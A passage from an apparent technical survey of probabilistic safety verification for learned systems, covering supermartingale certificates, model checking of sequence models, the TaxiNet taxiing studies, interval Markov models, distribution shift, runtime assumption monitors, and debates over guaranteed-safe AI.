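If such a function exists, the system reaches an unsafe state with probability at most 0.001, however long it runs. A random quantity that never rises in expectation is a supermartingale, so V is called a supermartingale certificate.

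To see why this works, we can follow V along a random run and freeze its value if the run reaches an unsafe state. The expected value starts at 1 or less and never rises, so it is at most 1 after n steps. Let q be the probability that the run reaches an unsafe state within those n steps. Such runs contribute at least 1000 × q to the expected value, and the others contribute at least 0. So 1000 × q ≤ 1, which means q ≤ 0.001. This holds for every n, so it also holds for an unlimited time horizon.

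In the earlier example, the car collides if the network misses the obstacle in three frames, each with probability 0.1. We can set V to 1 before the first frame, 10 after one miss, 100 after two and 1000 after three, and to 0 once the network detects the obstacle. At each frame, V has a 10% chance of growing tenfold and a 90% chance of falling to 0, so its expected next value equals its current value. The four conditions hold, so the collision probability is at most 0.001, which is its exact value in this case.

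For more complicated systems, a neural network can learn the function V. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) uses two programs that take turns. The learner trains V, and usually the controller as well, to meet the conditions at a finite set of states. The verifier then checks whether the conditions hold everywhere. If it finds a state where they may fail, the learner adds that state to its set and trains again. Žikelić and colleagues also want to prove that the system reaches a target, so they require V to fall in expectation by at least a fixed amount at each step until the system gets there.

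The verifier cannot check infinitely many states, so it checks the points of a grid. Suppose every state is within a distance τ of a grid point, and the expected fall in V changes by at most K per unit of distance. If the expected fall at a grid point is more than τ × K, then V also falls in expectation at every state within τ of that point. K follows from limits on how steeply V, the controller and the equations of motion can change. *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (2024) explains that other verifiers use branch and bound or solvers for formulas about real numbers.

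With a limit of three hours per run, Žikelić and colleagues proved that their controllers reach the target safely with probability at least 93.3% in a simple two-dimensional system, 92.1% for a pendulum and 90.4% for steering past two obstacles. These guarantees hold however long the system runs, but they allow failure rates of 7 to 10%. Proving a failure probability of at most 0.001 is harder because V must rise from 1 to 1000 between the starting states and the unsafe ones, instead of from 1 to about 10. This makes V steeper, which requires a finer grid, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

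In another experiment, they searched for certificates for three poorly trained controllers without changing the controllers, and found none. When they let the learner adjust the controller too, they proved bounds of 96.7% for the two-dimensional system and 80.9% for the obstacle task, but still could not prove one for the pendulum. A failed search doesn't show whether the original controller was unsafe or the search missed a valid certificate.

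Later work extended the idea. In *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), the value of V at the start is the upper bound on the failure probability, and training minimizes this value. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) covers systems that change continuously, including a pendulum with a neural controller.

Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) write that existing ways of finding certificates do not scale well to large or continuous state spaces. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, they propose taking V from the value function, an estimate of future reward that many learning algorithms already compute. They prove that this works for specifications that the controller meets with probability 1, but have tested it only on small grid worlds.

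Certificates avoid the huge state counts of finite models. However, the usual verifier needs a complete model of the system, according to Abate's *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025). For the braking car, that model would include equations for how the car's position determines the camera picture.

### Models that generate sequences

A language model produces one token (a word, part of a word or another symbol) at a time, with probabilities that depend on the tokens before it. The model is therefore a Markov chain whose states are the sequences written so far, but the chain is far too large to build in full. In *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*, Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) build only its more probable branches. They discard any token with a probability below 0.5% and any sequence with a total probability below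 0.0001, and stop after 20 tokens.

If the probability of following a kept branch and meeting the specification is p, and the discarded branches have total probability d, then the true probability of meeting the specification lies between p and p + d. The discarded branches play the same role as the undecided boxes in branch and bound.

The first test used a four-layer model with 53 tokens that plans how to manufacture a part. The specification requires the operations that give the part its shape to come before finishing operations. A version trained on 15% of the data matched the reference plan for every test part, yet on average 9.3% of its probability was in discarded branches. For a version trained on 70% of the data, this figure was 2.6%, and the average probability of a complete plan was between 0.974 and 1. None of the kept branches broke the ordering rule, but the discarded ones might,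 so the proved upper bound on the probability of a violation averages 2.6%.

The second model writes molecules as text, and has 87 million parameters and a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens. Spieker and colleagues gave it 200 short prompts, each of which took about nine minutes to analyse, and used a chemistry program to check whether each molecule was valid. For 90 prompts, the kept branches included at least one valid molecule. On average, these branches gave a complete molecule with probability 0.248 and a valid one with probability 0.084. Spieker and colleagues conclude that about two thirds of the complete molecules are invalid, but the kept branches cover only about a quarter of the total probability. The other 0.752 could in principle include many valid molecules, so the average probability of a valid one could be as high as 0.836.

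Long texts are a bigger problem. At any length, at most 10,000 sequences can each have a probability of 0.0001 or more, so the chain stays manageable however large the vocabulary is. But if the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 at every step, even the most likely sequence falls below 0.0001 after 88 tokens. For longer texts, the method would discard every branch, and the interval would run from 0 to 1. Lowering the threshold allows longer texts, but the chain can become much larger.

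## What a probability guarantee depends on

A probability guarantee applies to a specific property, time horizon, input distribution and system model, and a statistical guarantee also has a confidence level. Without these details, nobody can check a claim that a car is 99.9% safe. A complete claim might be that, with 95% confidence, the car stays more than 5 m from every obstacle throughout a one-hour drive with probability at least 0.999, for drives drawn from a particular Scenic program and run in a particular simulator. A proved bound needs a confidence level only if the model's probabilities were estimated from data.

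Changing any of these can change the probability a great deal. In the earlier fog example, one run in 1,000 was foggy and the crash probability was 0.0001. On a coast where one run in 20 is foggy, the same car crashes with probability 0.005, fifty times as high.

The system model includes assumptions about how errors at different moments are related. The earlier collision probability of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 is based on the assumption that the network's misses in the three frames are independent. If glare that hides the obstacle in the first frame always hides it in the other two, the collision probability is 0.1. The error rate per frame is the same in both cases, so tests on separate pictures cannot distinguish them.

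The time horizon matters because small risks add up. If a system fails with probability p at each step, independently of the other steps, it fails at some point in n steps with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a system fails independently with probability p = 1/10,000 at each step, the chance of at least one failure in n = 10,000 steps is 63%. A car that adjusts its brakes ten times a second takes that many steps in less than 17 minutes. Keeping the total risk below 1% over that time requires a failure probability of about one in a million per step. If failures may depend on each other, the only general upper bound is n × p, which is 100% for the original values and therefore uninformative. Supermartingale certificates avoid this problem because their bounds hold for unlimited time.

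### An aircraft that steers by camera

TaxiNet is a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that keeps aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. It estimates from a camera picture how far the aircraft is from the line and which way it is heading, and a controller steers accordingly. In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network with a table of error rates. They divided the position into five bands and the heading into three, then counted the network's mistakes on 11,108 images with known answers.

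In 7,035 of these images the aircraft was heading straight. The network classified 4,748 of them correctly, 2,139 as "left" and 148 as "right". In the resulting Markov chain, the controller of an aircraft heading straight receives the correct heading with probability 0.675, "left" with probability 0.304 and "right" with probability 0.021. The controller's rules and the equations of motion determine the next state, and the process repeats. The size of the network no longer affects how long the analysis takes, and a model checker can analyse 30 steps in less than 0.1 seconds.

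Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time check that looks for patterns of neuron activity that tend to accompany large errors. If an image fails the check, the camera takes another, and after a set number of failures in a row the system hands over to a fallback such as the pilot. Of the 11,108 images, 9,125 passed. The paper gives the results only as plots, but calculating three moves by hand from the published model gives a probability of leaving the taxiway of about 0.9% without the check and 0.4% with it. The probability of turning too far falls from about 1.7% to 0.8%.

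In the model, every new picture passes the check with probability 0.821, whether or not the previous one passed. But a picture taken a moment after a failed one shows almost the same scene, so it will often fail for the same reason. The real system would probably hand over to the pilot more often than the model predicts.

The error rates are estimates, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used the tool FACT to turn the image counts into confidence intervals for the final probabilities. The intervals were narrower with the check than without it. This calculation was much slower, and within two hours it finished only for the shortest horizon, which the figures above use. Păsăreanu and colleagues argue that a short horizon is enough because the system only steers between one waypoint and the next.

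The intervals also leave out errors that never occurred in the data. The network did not mistake "left" for "right" in any of the 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, so the calculation treats this mistake as impossible. By the zero-failure rule, the images show only that its rate is below about 0.14%, at 95% confidence.

More images would narrow the intervals, but the analysis would still assume that the aircraft will encounter the same mix of images as in the test set.

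### One error rate for two kinds of light

TaxiNet's overall accuracy depends on that mix. In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) divided the images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated the heading correctly in 91.25% of the bright images and 53.87% of the dark ones. The 2023 counts give 70% for all images together, which is too low for an aircraft in bright conditions and too high for one in dark conditions.

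Watson and colleagues built a separate Markov chain for each condition. For a stretch of 20 steps, they computed the probability of an error (the aircraft leaving the permitted range of position or heading) from every starting state, and the probability of ending in each other state. These probabilities form a matrix for each condition, and multiplying the matrices gives the result for any sequence of bright and dark stretches. The table shows the highest error probability over two stretches when the aircraft starts centred and straight with probability at least 0.9.

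| Light in the two stretches | Highest error probability |
|---|---|
| Bright, then bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, then dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, then bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, then dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled error rates | 30.7% |

The pooled figure is ten times too high for a bright day and far too low for a dark one. The pooled model also redraws the lighting at every step, so the controller can correct a mistake made in the dark during a few bright steps, even though there are none at night.

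An operator may not know in advance how the light will change. For this case, Watson and colleagues look for a condition on the aircraft's state that limits the error probability of the next stretch to ε in either light, and that holds again at the end of the stretch if no error has occurred. The error probability over k stretches is then at most 1 − (1 − ε)^k, regardless of the order in which the lighting changes. They proved this for ε = 0.306, which gives bounds of 31% for one stretch, 52% for two and 84% for five. These bounds are valid but too high to justify using the system in changing light. For bright light alone, Watson and colleagues could use ε = 0.01, which gives a bound of 9.6% after ten stretches.

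Watson and colleagues advise taking the figures "with a grain of salt" because the models are coarse. Their method also treats light as either bright or dark, so it does not cover dusk.

### Ranges in place of exact probabilities

A convex Markov decision process replaces each exact probability with a set of possible values, usually a range. "Convex" means that any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. The verifier computes the worst result over all values in the sets. If the braking car's network misses an obstacle in each frame independently, with a probability between 0.08 and 0.12, the collision probability lies between 0.0005 and 0.0017. Puggelli and colleagues, including Li and Seshia, showed in 2013 that the time needed to check such models grows only polynomially with their size.

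Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, applied probability ranges to emergency braking. Their simulated car used the image network YOLO11 to detect a parked car and had to stop more than 5 m from it. They divided the distance to the obstacle into bins and computed a Clopper–Pearson interval for the detection rate in each bin. For 95% confidence that the intervals for ten bins are all correct, each interval needs a confidence level of 99.5%.

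These intervals cover only the average detection rate in a bin, and the rate may vary within the bin. Cleaveland and colleagues therefore fitted a smooth curve to the detection rate and widened each interval by how much the curve changes within the bin. Narrow bins need little widening, but they contain fewer pictures, so their original intervals are wider.

In a test of the method, the car approached at 20 m/s from 50 m away and crashed in 330 of 500 runs, so the true crash probability is between 62% and 70% at 95% confidence. The model with widened ranges gave an interval that contained this result for every bin width tested, whereas a model with single estimated detection rates did not for any of them.

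The proof assumes that the curve captures how much the detection rate varies within a bin. It also assumes that the pictures are independent, but the 181,000 pictures in this experiment came from only 500 approaches, and neighbouring frames look alike. The effective sample is therefore smaller than the one used in the formula, and the intervals should be somewhat wider. All the pictures showed the same red Toyota, so the ranges may not hold for a motorcycle.

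### When the environment changes

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which engineers measured a system and those in which it operates. If they can measure the size of the shift, they can add it to the bound. In the simplest version, the failure probability can rise by at most the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. When the share of foggy runs goes from 0.001 to 0.05, this distance is 0.049, so the crash probability of 0.0001 can rise to at most 0.0491. The actual value in the example was 0.005, so the bound holds but is about ten times the actual value. *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) derives limits on the added risk from a computable measure of the shift and properties of the trained model.

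Often nobody knows the size of the shift, particularly if the learned system causes it. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (2026) describes such a case in a power grid. A fast learned model scores how likely the loss of a single component is to overload a line, and a slow, accurate calculation checks the cases that look dangerous. A safe cut-off score chosen from past data stops being safe when a learned controller runs the grid closer to its limits, because the same score then corresponds to a higher risk. Reweighting the old data, as in importance sampling, requires knowing how much more common each situation has become, which is unknown here. The method instead keeps checking a fresh sample of current cases with the accurate calculation.

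*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) also certifies a controller on new runs, with starting states drawn from the deployment distribution. This removes the distribution shift at the time of the test, but the certificate no longer holds when conditions change again.

In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) supplement the guarantee with the probability that the old model still describes the new environment. They first build a model that gives error rates as ranges, as Cleaveland and colleagues do, and prove a lower bound on the probability of success. Then they collect data in the new environment and compute, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges.

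In one test, a simulated agent had to reach a target whose position it could only estimate. The proved lower bound on the probability of success was 58%, and every run in the original environment succeeded. Peper and colleagues then added a constant error to the estimates. In ten environments with large errors, the success rate fell to between 2.5% and 50.5%, so the bound no longer held. Their method for estimating the probability that the model still applied gave 0 in these environments, compared with 0.65 to 0.78 in the original. They left out smaller errors because they could not tell whether the model still applied, although engineers would most need help in those cases.

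The second number is the median over all states, but the guarantee requires the model to fit in every state at once. The calculation treats the states as independent, so even if each of the test's 576 states fitted with a probability of 99%, the probability that they all fitted would be only 0.3%. The median is useful for detecting large shifts, but it is not the confidence in the guarantee.

### Checking assumptions during operation

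A system can also check the assumptions behind a guarantee while it runs. An aircraft with TaxiNet could measure the brightness of each picture and return control to the pilot in the dark, so that the network is used only in conditions where it works well. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2022) uses a separate monitor for each assumption to estimate the probability that it holds. A formula then combines these estimates into a confidence that the guarantee still applies.

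Brightness is easy to measure, but a car cannot directly observe how often its network misses pedestrians, because it has no record of the ones it missed. A monitor can compare the camera with radar, or check whether the network failed to detect a now plainly visible object in earlier frames. These checks take time, and the car may be too close to stop by the time they find a problem. The complete claim must therefore also cover the monitor's errors and the safety of the fallback.

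### Failure rates too low to test

Tests alone cannot confirm the very low rates required for the most dangerous failures. Butler and Finelli made this argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A common target for critical aircraft systems is at most one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the zero-failure rule, confirming this at 95% confidence takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Even 10,000 copies running in parallel would need 34 years.

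When separate teams write several versions of a program that vote on each output, the system's reliability depends on whether the versions fail independently. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, both will rarely fail together. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli argue that showing that failures are independent at such low rates would take as much testing as showing that the whole system is reliable.

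Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation did a similar calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 mph. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same fleet. A major software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles, because a different system drove them.

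These calculations use only the test as evidence. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) argue that assessors usually have earlier evidence too, for example from the design or from simulations. Suppose assessors are 90% sure that a car has a tenth of the human death rate, and it then drives 27.5 million miles without a death. If the only alternative is that the car is ten times as dangerous as a human driver, the probability of that alternative drops from 10% to 0.6%. If the alternative is that the car is only slightly worse than a human driver, the probability drops only to 7.8%, because such a car would probably also have driven that far without a death. Zhao and colleagues therefore calculate with the least favourable prior that fits what the assessors can justify. Prior evidence that assessors can defend can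 save many miles of testing.

Another reply is to rely on proved components. Littlewood and Rushby (2012) studied systems with two channels, either of which can prevent an accident. The first might be a braking system with a neural network, and the second a simple radar brake whose software has been proved correct. If the first fails in one emergency out of 10,000, and there is a 1% chance that the second has any fault at all, both fail together with probability at most 1/10,000 × 1/100, or one in a million. This bound doesn't require the two channels to fail independently, because whether the second has a fault doesn't change from one emergency to the next. However, the 1% must include everything the proof leaves out, such as a broken radar or an obstacle that radar cannot detect. It is a judgement about the proof and its model, and no test of reasonable length can confirm it.

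### From braking systems to general AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse, Seshia, Abate and colleagues propose extending such guarantees to general-purpose AI. They argue that testing alone cannot give enough assurance for systems that could do great harm. In their framework, a world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the outside world, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee may be a bound on the probability of harm.

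The world model has the same role as the environment model for the braking car, but has to cover far more. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Dickson objects that proofs are about symbols and apply to the physical world only through a model, and that no adequate model exists for the most serious threats. Predicting whether a new molecule or virus will harm people would require a model of human biology far beyond current science and more detailed measurements than anyone can make. Dickson also doubts that advanced AI will remove these obstacles soon. AI can already write some of the proofs, as in the ScenicProver work, but this does not provide the missing model.

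Supporters reply that the world model does not have to be complete. It can include ranges and open choices for whatever is unknown, provided they cover what really happens. This makes a false guarantee less likely but may make the bound useless. For example, a model that allows a new molecule to have any effect on the body would rule out every drug. The proposal therefore depends on whether scientists can narrow the ranges enough to approve useful actions without excluding real dangers.

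Supporters can also start with narrower tasks. An AI that only schedules power stations needs a model of the grid, which engineers largely have, and a verifier could check each schedule before anyone uses it. A guarantee for this system is much more plausible than one for an assistant that talks to millions of people, because the assistant's effects depend on what people do with its answers. But this approach leaves the general systems that motivated the proposal without a guarantee.

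Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest comparing the world model's predictions with events while the AI operates, and switching to a safer mode when the two differ. This works best when errors show up early and people can still reverse the damage. For example, a grid operator can correct a bad schedule within minutes, but a released virus may spread for weeks before anyone notices that the model was wrong.
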